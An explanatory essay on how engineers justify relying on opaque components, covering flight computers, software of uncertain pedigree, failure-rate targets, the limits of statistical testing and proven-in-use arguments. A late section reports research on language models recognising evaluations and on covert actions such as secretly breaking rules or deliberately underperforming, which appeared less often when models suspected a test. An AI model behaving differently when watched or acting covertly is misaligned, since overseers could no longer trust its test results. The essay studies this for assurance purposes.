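# How engineers justify relying on components they do not fully understand

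## What it means to rely on a part that nobody fully understands

Engineers build aircraft, power stations, telephone networks and cars from parts they understand only in outline. An *opaque component* is a part whose inner workings nobody on the project understands well enough to predict its behaviour from its design. *Assurance* is the work of justifying a claim that a system will fail harmfully no more often than a stated limit, such as once in a million uses. Opaque components make assurance harder because the most natural way to justify such a claim is to explain how the system works.

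Engineers relied on things they did not fully understand long before computers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, begin their account of this practice with houses, boats, bridges and mines, which could fall down, break up or catch fire, and whose builders relied on some grasp of stress and strength. Computers changed the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that software fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a beam breaks when the load on it grows too large.

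### A flight computer, layer by layer

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose pitched down without a command. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to Daniels (2026) in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* The suspected component was the Elevator Aileron Computer, or ELAC, which positions the surfaces that control pitch and roll. A month later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The company's alert to airlines, excerpted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, traced the weakness to the combination of ELAC B hardware and L104 software, and called for a different version. RTÉ reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected. The American accident investigators had not finished when Daniels wrote, so radiation was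 still the manufacturer's explanation and not an official finding, although the Belgian solar data centre, SIDC, considers it likely in *Single Event Upset*.

Several firms each held part of the knowledge of that computer. Thales, an aerospace and defence company, makes it. Yet Thales told Reuters that the functionality in question depended on software outside its responsibility, a remark that engineers passed around on a system-safety mailing list under the heading *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*

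A typical flight computer runs application code that contains the control laws, the formulas that turn a movement of the pilot's stick into the angle of a control surface. Under that code there is often an operating system kernel, which shares out the processor's time. A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, and the processor executes them. The firm that wrote the application code can account for every line of it, but it usually buys the rest. For the kernel, it has an interface manual and perhaps the source code, for a fee. For the compiler, it has the language standard, a list of known bugs and the option of reading the output. For the processor, it has an instruction manual and a list of errata, but the chip maker keeps the circuit design. At some layer, the firm no longer knows how the component works and has only a description of what it should do.

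Regulators have also had to accept systems they could not fully check. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems so that engineers can rigorously check them, reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the A320 even though Brian Perry, its head of avionics and electrical systems, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

### Three sources of opacity

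Sometimes the supplier knows how a part works but withholds the internals from the buyer. *COTS* (commercial off-the-shelf) products are bought ready-made, often without access to their internals. *SOUP* (software of uncertain pedigree) is existing software whose development nobody documented well enough for an outsider to judge it. The terms overlap, but a vendor can sell an off-the-shelf kernel with extensive evidence of how it was developed, and a firm's own twenty-year-old library, whose developers have all retired, can be SOUP.

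Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome summarize research for the UK Health and Safety Executive in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*. Their examples of SOUP include graphics libraries, compilers, operating system kernels, database engines and complete boxes such as programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Their worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on the safe handling of explosive dusts. It ran on Microsoft Windows, and its developers built it with Microsoft's C++ compiler and a commercial version of the programming language Prolog. The developers' evidence for trusting these products was mainly their large number of users and the suppliers' track record. Engineers put checks around SOUP partly because it tends to include functions that the buyer never asked for, any of which might interfere with the safety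 function.

A design can also be too large for anyone to understand, even when it is fully documented. Engineers sometimes propose building a function in hardware to avoid software problems, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that this usually doesn't help, because if the function demands similar complexity either way, the hardware version may be just as hard to validate. A thermostat made from a bi-metallic strip is easier to trust than a software one because it is simpler. They add that digital systems are discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can produce an entirely different output. An engineer who has load-tested a bridge at ten and twenty tonnes can infer something about how it will behave at fifteen, but two passed software tests don't justify the same inference about the cases between them.

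Training is the newest reason that engineers may not fully understand a component. A *learned model* is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a design that people wrote. Its owner may be able to print out every number inside it but has no design to check those numbers against. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers arrive at the behaviour experimentally, using a large but limited set of examples, and that the result does not support the kind of understanding that conventional assurance depends on.

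The remedy depends on why the part is not understood. If the supplier withholds information, a contract can require its disclosure. If the part is too large to follow, a simpler design, or more staff with better tools, can help. These remedies do little for a learned model, because the missing design rationale never existed. A large neural network that a car maker buys as a sealed module has all three problems, since the supplier keeps it closed, it is too big to read, and nobody designed it in detail.

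### When the parts have different owners

In the examples so far, one firm decided what went into the product, but often no single firm does. Once the A320 leaves the gate, it joins a traffic system of airports, airlines, radar stations and control centres under many different managements. This is a *system of systems*, which is made up of *constituent systems* that are useful on their own and that separate owners run and change.

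The standard account of systems of systems, the engineer Mark Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), sets two tests. The constituents must have operational independence, meaning that they could still do useful work if the system were taken apart. They must also have managerial independence, meaning that they are actually run for their own purposes under their own management. An air defence network passes both tests if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate independently. A single missile fails the tests, however intricate it is, because its motor and sensor have neither kind of independence. By the same reasoning, an airliner is an ordinary system, while the US National Airspace System is a common example of a system of systems. Later summaries, such as IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*, list five characteristics, adding evolutionary development,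 emergent behaviour and geographic distribution. Maier rejected both geographic distribution and the complexity of the parts as tests.

Distance between constituents does little to make a system harder to understand; in Maier's view it only limits the kinds of connection that designers can use. Separate ownership does much more, since nobody has the right to inspect every constituent. Maier traces many troubled projects to developers who overestimated their control over the whole. Independent change may be worse in the long run, because the constituent that an engineer assessed last spring may not be the one running today. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, describes "system coalitions", which have no formal governance and rely on courtesy to manage such changes. The managers of a data feed, for example, would not change its format without warning the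 others.

Emergent behaviour is a harder case because it appears only in the whole, so a person could know every part perfectly and still miss it. Maier notes that the Internet's basic protocols are very prone to collective effects in transmission and routing, and that designers had to choose parameters carefully to keep the network from collapsing. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish component failures from *system failures*, in which parts that all meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Their examples include the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, though some of their cases combine a system failure with a component fault. They also think current learned models are unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures.

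### Faults, failures and how often they happen

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as the same. A *fault* is a defect in a design or a part. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault causes. A *failure* is a departure from required behaviour, which the error may cause if nothing catches it first.

On Airbus's account of the JetBlue flight, radiation altered data inside the ELAC, and the altered data were the error. The fault was arguably version L104's susceptibility to radiation, rather than the radiation itself, which aircraft meet all the time. The failure was an elevator movement that nobody had commanded. For the aircraft as a whole, the ELAC's failure was itself a fault. The autopilot corrected the pitch after four or five seconds, according to the preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, *Incident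 to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The alert to airlines, as AirInsight quotes it, described a worse possibility, a movement that might exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear.

Engineers can act at several points in this chain. They can keep faults out (*fault avoidance*) or correct errors before they spread (*fault tolerance*). They can also make sure that failures do little harm and allow recovery, as when a failed train comes to a halt. The familiar form of fault tolerance is redundancy, or fitting spare copies. It works well against wear, since two parts seldom wear out at the same moment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the usual redundancy calculations ignore design faults, which identical copies of a program all share. When supposedly separate components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

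The best way to express how often a component fails depends on its job. For a computer that controls something continuously, such as the ELAC, a rate per hour makes sense. For a protection system that is rarely needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, the better measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. The frequency of demands converts one measure into the other. If a reactor needs its shutdown system once a year, and that system fails on one demand in a thousand, the operator should expect one unprotected emergency in a thousand years. Littlewood and Strigini treat the choice of measure as a matter of judgment. For example, safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

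Every such figure is based on an assumed *operational profile*, the inputs a component receives in use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system differs greatly in reliability from one site to another. For automated vehicles, engineers also specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system should work, such as a dry motorway in daylight.

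Safety standards use *integrity levels* to set how strong the evidence for a component must be. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, has design assurance levels (DAL) E to A. DUST-EXPERT had to meet SIL 2, which Bishop and colleagues take to mean a dangerous result in between one in a thousand and one in a hundred consultations. Bloomfield and Rushby use a rougher scale, on which weak assurance corresponds to a failure rate of about 10⁻³ (one in a thousand), modest to 10⁻⁶, strong to 10⁻⁹ and exceptional to 10⁻¹².

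A DAL records the rigour of the work that went into a program, and engineers infer the low failure rate from that work rather than measuring it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage in which the aviation guidance declines to recommend methods that predict software reliability from development data, on the ground that their results do not deserve confidence.

Engineers have to write this inference out. They do so in an *assurance case*, or *safety case* when the subject is safety, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A claim might be that the ELAC will make a dangerous elevator movement no more than once in a billion flight hours. The evidence consists of observations such as test results, inspection records and hours in service. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, which takes a lot of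 reasoning when the component is opaque. Even after a component passes a thousand tests, engineers still have to argue what those results show about the next million flights.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The most quoted target in this field is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, one in a billion, and it looks more exact than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the certification rules. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and it must be so unlikely that nobody anticipates it during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. That life comes to about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, with an average length of about 90 minutes:

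10⁸ to 10⁹ flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁹ flight hours

One failure in that many hours is a rate between roughly 7 × 10⁻⁹ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, hence "about 10⁻⁹".

Littlewood and Strigini say that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that the fleet ever suffers such a failure. That implies about 10⁸ flying hours in total, or 100,000 per aircraft, which is a little over nine hours a day. They conclude that the requirement, though it sounds severe, is not unreasonable, because the system is likely to be one of many safety-critical systems on board.

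The result depends on the size of the fleet. If each of the 6,000 aircraft in the A320 recall flew the same 100,000 hours, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would give 0.6 expected failures and about a 45 per cent chance of at least one (1 − e⁻⁰·⁶). For a fleet that large, this rate is hard to reconcile with "not anticipated to occur".

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident history. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of serious accidents, and new designs were to do no worse than that share, which was one accident per ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Nobody could check such a total until the numerical analysis of every system was complete. So the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance evenly among them,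 which gave each one 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If all hundred conditions were exactly at their limit, Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of a thousand aircraft would be expected to have about ten catastrophes over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini note that the civil aviation requirement at the time also had a large exception, since it excluded software faults. They thought this was unreasonable and argued that where regulators treat the other risks numerically, software should face a numerical requirement too, and somebody should have to demonstrate that the software meets it.

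Public expectations may push self-driving cars toward a safety target similar to the one for airliners. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, a little over ten per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, roughly ten times better than today, and doubt that the public would accept it. They cite Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. They find a target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible, which would be about as strict as the target for airliners, or stricter.

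### Two stances towards the opaque part

Conventional engineering approaches such figures mainly through fault avoidance, with near-complete understanding of the design behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible at present for learned models, and they describe two other ways to proceed. From the *dependability* perspective, engineers arrange the surroundings so that little trust rests on the opaque component. They might add a *runtime monitor*, a simpler component that checks another while it runs and steps in when a limit is about to be broken. From the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers seek justified trust in the component itself, by means of careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination. (The labels are a convenience. Specialists in dependability ordinarily treat the two words as synonyms.)

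In practice, the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives differ in how much the assurance case depends on the component behaving well, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "credit" it gets. A pure trustworthiness case gives the component full credit, while a pure dependability case gives it none. In a pure dependability case, the engineer supposes that the neural network might output anything and has to show that the rest of the system keeps the result safe. Bloomfield and Rushby work near the dependability end, and they say its methods closely resemble earlier ones for COTS and SOUP. They say practitioners of the trustworthiness perspective often fail to assess potential harms realistically, or to ask how much confidence those harms require. They grant that both perspectives have merit when done well.

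Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the dependability perspective has its own difficulty. A monitor can step in only if its designers have defined precisely what counts as going wrong. They can do that for an elevator angle, but a monitor that prevents car collisions needs to know where the other vehicles are, information that is difficult to get without another learned model to interpret camera images. The monitor then has some of the opacity it was meant to contain. Bloomfield and Rushby propose nesting the defences, so that a simpler or different guard watches any guard that uses learning, and trust ultimately rests on conventionally engineered parts. This reduces how much engineers must trust the learned perception, but as long as a safety function depends on camera images, they must trust it to some degree and need evidence to justify doing so.

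Real systems therefore lie between the two stances. Even for conventional aircraft parts, *AMJ 25.1309*, an earlier European text on system safety, stated that any single fail-safe technique is "seldom adequate". The position can also vary within one product. A car's speed limiter may not require trust in a learned model, while its emergency brake depends on one to recognise a pedestrian.

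## What failure-free testing can show

Engineers can test a component without understanding it, so testing is the obvious first step when they don't fully know how a part works. They run the part under conditions like those it will meet in use, count the failures and infer how it will perform. How widely that inference applies depends on what they can assume about conditions they didn't test.

### Why a few propeller tests went a long way

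During the First World War, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing model propellers in a wind tunnel. Their first report covered 48 models, and their *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* added 16 more. They systematically varied the blade shape, air speed and rotation speed, according to *the durand lesley propeller collection* (2015), a blog post about the models. In a 1979 article listed in Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti used the tests as a case study in engineering method. He thought they showed how engineers can get dependable design data while the theory of a device is still inadequate.

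The method works because propeller performance varies smoothly. A later study, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, plotted the speed of the slipstream against the speed of the blade tips, both relative to the speed of flight. The curve was a straight line within the range of normal flight, so a designer could use it to read off values between measurements. The models were smaller than real propellers, so Durand and Lesley, in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, flew five full-sized propellers and compared the results with those from the wind tunnel.

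Smooth behaviour also lets engineers test with a margin. If a shaft survives one and a half times the greatest load it will carry in use, it will very probably survive ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning requires an identifiable stress, such as load or heat, that makes failure more likely as it rises.

Software usually offers neither advantage, because its output can change abruptly between two neighbouring inputs and there is rarely a single stress to increase. Testers do "stress test" operating systems by flooding them with traffic, but Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a debugging aid rather than a measure of dependability, because nobody knows how such a load relates to the chance of failure in ordinary use. Testers of opaque software therefore mostly have to rely on how much representative use it has completed without failure.

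### A billion hours to justify a billion hours

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how long it is likely to continue. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). They also imagine an observer with no prior knowledge, who treats every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives more weight to the rates that fit t₀ clean hours well. The revised belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of survival over it gives:

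P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the next million. The chance is always 50 per cent when the period ahead is as long as the failure-free period already observed. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. That is about 115,000 years, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that even 1,000 copies running side by side would need more than a century.

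Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. They therefore consider an observer who has some faith in the developers' methods and who, after running the program for 1,000 hours without failure, gives it a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, that observer must have put the chance at 45.8 per cent before the first test. The 1,000 hours added 4.2 percentage points, so the observer had nearly all of the final confidence before testing began.

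Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar limit at about the same time by a different method. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the classical statistics of life testing, in which engineers run many copies of a product and wait for failures. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. An estimate based on a single failure would also be very imprecise.

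### Counting demands instead of hours

Tests can show much more about a component that acts only occasionally. If a shutdown system fails on exactly one demand in 1,000, its chance of surviving n independent demands is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1 per cent at about n = 4,600. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the figure as 4,602 failure-free demands for 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³. A claim ten times as strong needs about ten times as many demands, so a bound of one failure in 10,000 would take about 46,000.

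If a plant calls on its shutdown system once a year, 4,602 demands represent 4,602 years of operation, but a test rig may get through them in weeks. Butler and Finelli show how much the testing time depends on how often a system receives inputs in use. They suppose that each test takes a tenth of a second and that the target is again a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that receives one input a day then needs 1.32 years of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. Flight controls receive inputs at a high rate, and engineers can do little to lower it.

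Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was one of the easier cases. Its computer-based protection system originally had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the computer. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive statistical testing supported the figure directly, with high confidence, only after the regulators had licensed the reactor.

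The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini are often cited for a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they deny having set one in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their look back after 20 years. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment reproduced real conditions and could recognise a wrong answer.

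### Debugging runs into diminishing returns

This section has so far assumed a program that has passed every test. Most programs fail some tests, and their developers then repair them. *Reliability growth models* are statistical methods that use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how dependable the repaired program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control system and compared the estimated time to the next failure with the testing time needed to reach that level of reliability. The table gives times in the units of the original data.

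| Failures found so far | Total running time on test | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because some faults cause failures more often than others. The frequent ones show up early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

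Butler and Finelli extended such a trend to the level of reliability that aviation requires. They used data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

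Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on every repair working. A bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. To rule this out, the developers need another long run without failures, so the formula t₀/(t₀ + t) applies again.

### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same kind of calculation to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. Google had 55 self-driving test cars at the time, and a fleet of 100 running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

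Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting a ceiling on it. An estimate within 20 per cent of the truth, at the same confidence, needs roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* questioned the assumption of only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, but a fleet of that size is already carrying the public, so its mileage is a service record rather than a test done before deciding to deploy.

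### Starting with confidence

All these calculations treat the component as a sealed box about which nobody knows anything. An engineer who knows how the developers built and checked it can begin with some confidence that it contains no relevant fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine that prior confidence with test results. Let c be the confidence that the software is fault-free, and q the chance that it fails in any one hour if it is faulty. After n clean hours, the chance of m more is:

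P = [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Fault-free software never fails, so P cannot fall below c, however long the future. But nobody knows q. Rushby and colleagues rely on a worst-case result from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, which lets the assessor use the value of q that makes P smallest. The method is therefore called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The most damaging faults cause failures rarely enough to be missed in testing but often enough to appear soon afterwards. For c = 95 per cent and a future ten times as long as the test, the worst q is about one failure in every 4n hours.

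The formulas give these chances of further failure-free running after n clean hours:

| Further running | No prior knowledge | At least, if 50% confident of no fault | At least, if 95% confident of no fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| n hours | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 10n hours | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |
| Without limit | 0% | 50% | 95% |

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if an assessor is already 95 per cent confident that software is fault-free, n hours without failure can support a prediction about roughly the next 10n. The gain over the first column is large, but little of it comes from the testing. The assessor would already have given the software at least a 95 per cent chance of running for those 10n hours without failure, and the test added 1.4 percentage points. The argument is therefore only as strong as the grounds for the 95 per cent, which have to come from development records or proof.

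Even ten times the length of a feasible test falls far short of an aircraft type's lifetime. Flight tests before certification might supply 1,000 flights, while the whole fleet may make 10⁸ to 10⁹. Rushby and colleagues answer that the regulator can at first ask for confidence in only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger, a process called *bootstrapping*. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10⁴ hours of testing support 10⁵ hours of early service. Four more tenfold steps would reach 10⁹ hours.

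Rushby and colleagues present this as the first scientific explanation of why software certification works in industries such as commercial aviation, but they offer it as a hypothesis to test. For instance, they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have excluded. The explanation needs some test like this because it came after the practice it explains, and regulators did not design the system around these formulas.

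### Who bears the risk while confidence grows?

Researchers have applied bootstrapping to cars. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give a mathematical form to the familiar plan of starting with limited operation and expanding it as long as no accident occurs. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, objects that this makes members of the public part of the experiment. In the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he says that pure bootstrapping from test exposure puts road users at undue risk. A dangerous car may go a month without an accident by luck, and engineers following the plan would then put more of those cars on the road. In the outline of his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe.

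Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman's objection applies when clean mileage is the only evidence, and that he accepts bootstrapping when it begins with justified confidence. His 2022 abstract seems to conflict with that reading, because in it he also rejects bootstrapping from "probably perfect" arguments, which sound much like high prior confidence that there are no faults. He proposes bootstrapping from the safety case instead of from vehicle testing. The two sides may be closer than their language suggests, since both want strong reasons to believe the vehicle is safe before the public encounters it. They seem to differ over whether a probability of perfection can ever be such a reason for a self-driving car.

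Bloomfield and Rushby grant that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is already tolerable and experience only lowers the estimate, in line with the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This answers the fairness objection if the prior confidence is sound, but if it is inflated, the first passengers and pedestrians face a greater risk than estimated. Starting with a small fleet exposes fewer people to that risk without making the product safer.

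### What changes when the component is learned

Conservative Bayesian inference in its basic form is little help with a learned model, because hardly anyone could claim to be 95 per cent confident that a large neural network contains no fault. Developers of a pedestrian detector usually know that it misses some pedestrians, since they have measured how many. A single relevant failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, which removes the floor under P. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker starting assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that the method can also start from a belief that the failure probability is very small. It cites preliminary work on classifiers that sort inputs into two categories, and studies of cases in which road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the required reliability.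 Someone still has to justify the belief that the failure probability is small, without a design rationale to appeal to.

The tests also rest on assumptions, beginning with **representative inputs**. The figure of 4,602 holds only if testers draw demands at random, each with the same probability it has in real use. For a reactor shutdown system, engineers can list the types of emergency and estimate how often each occurs. Nobody has such a list for city traffic, where many dangerous situations have never been recorded. The mix of inputs to a general-purpose chatbot is even less stable, because users find new purposes for it after release and some deliberately search for inputs that make it fail. Testers must also keep their examples out of the training data, or the model may already have learned the answers.

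The demands have to be independent too. A camera taking ten frames a second collects 4,602 frames in under eight minutes, but if they all show the same empty road, they amount to little more than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if a conservative assessor is unsure how closely the results of successive runs are linked, then for some prior beliefs a long enough series of successes must lower the assessor's confidence. This is because a very long run of successes can also be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another, in which case they provide little evidence about how the system will handle a new situation.

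Testing also needs a reliable way to tell whether each result is correct, which engineers call a *test oracle*. The oracle for a shutdown system can check whether the control rods dropped in time. For a driving system, somebody has to establish where every pedestrian really was, and for a model that writes medical advice, an expert may have to read each answer. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, 4,602 apparently clean tests support a claim of one failure in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind. This is a danger when testers use one learned model to grade another, because both may have learned the same blind spot from similar data.

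**An unchanged component** is the assumption that commercial practice breaks most often. The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) treats the failure rate as constant, so hours logged by one version are not evidence about the next without a further argument. Engineers can often show which functions of a conventional program are unaffected by a small change, but they can seldom do so after retraining a model, which may change millions of its parameters at once. Koopman says in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* that phased deployment, which developers often argue makes an update safe, has the same problem as bootstrapping from test exposure. Even with fixed parameters, a model that keeps a memory of earlier conversations may behave differently over time because it starts each new request in a different state.

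Engineers can reuse some evidence after a change if they have grounds to think that the new situation is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that moves to an operating context with fewer adverse scenarios. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident in the system and 90 per cent confident that the move makes things no worse. After 200 clean scenarios in the new context, conservative confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old context raises it to about 89.9 per cent, and further old data hardly help. The assessor's prior beliefs, including the doubt about whether the contexts are comparable, set this limit.

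### When the component recognises the test

Engineers who rely on failure-free tests also assume that the component behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. For a propeller, this is too obvious to state. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption with diesel engines whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A learned model can come to behave differently when tested without anyone programming it to. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, and it matters for assurance when the model also behaves differently as a result.

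In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that language models could often tell test transcripts from records of real use when asked. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to reason about a written specification that forbids "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of evaluation, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and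 the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and that unawareness made them more frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Even taken at face value, a rate of 0.4 per cent means one covert action in every 250 trials designed to provoke them.

If a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only about 460 of 4,602 clean results carry any information about real use. Those 460 support an upper limit of one in 100 on the probability of failure, instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the results put no limit on how often it fails in service. More testing of the same kind does not help, because the new tests have the same giveaways.

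Testers can make a test harder for the model to distinguish from real use by replaying requests from real users. This is simplest when the model only has to answer. If it also sends emails or edits files, testers must provide mailboxes and file systems that respond as real ones would over many steps, and any oddity in them may reveal the test.

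## What years of service can show

A component in service runs under real conditions, so nobody has to simulate them. The installed units of a popular industrial controller may also together run for more hours in a month than its developers could test it in a laboratory. Engineers who rely on this record call the component *proven in use*. Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, this argument lets a buyer use a part that was not developed to the standard's rules. The standard's publisher notes in a specification on reused software that engineers often prefer to build on existing software instead of writing their own (IEC, 2016), so demand for this option is strong.

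### The conditions attached to "proven in use"

Engineers need more than a long record to call a component proven in use. *Proven in use*, a definition from exida, which certifies safety equipment, also requires a revision history, a fault-reporting system, and data on failures in the field. The standard sets how much operating history each integrity level needs. The automation company Omron cites a clause that requires the earlier conditions of use to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" those in the new system. If they differ in any way, the buyer must address the differences with analysis and testing. *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021), a guide for users of the standard, adds that the user's records must separate safe failures from dangerous ones and track revisions of the firmware, the software built into a device.

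Without these conditions, a clean record could easily mislead. A manufacturer can change a component's software but keep the model number, so that most of the recorded hours come from a different version. A new application may depend on functions that earlier customers rarely used. And if users restart a device when it freezes and don't report the problem, the manufacturer may think the device is working well.

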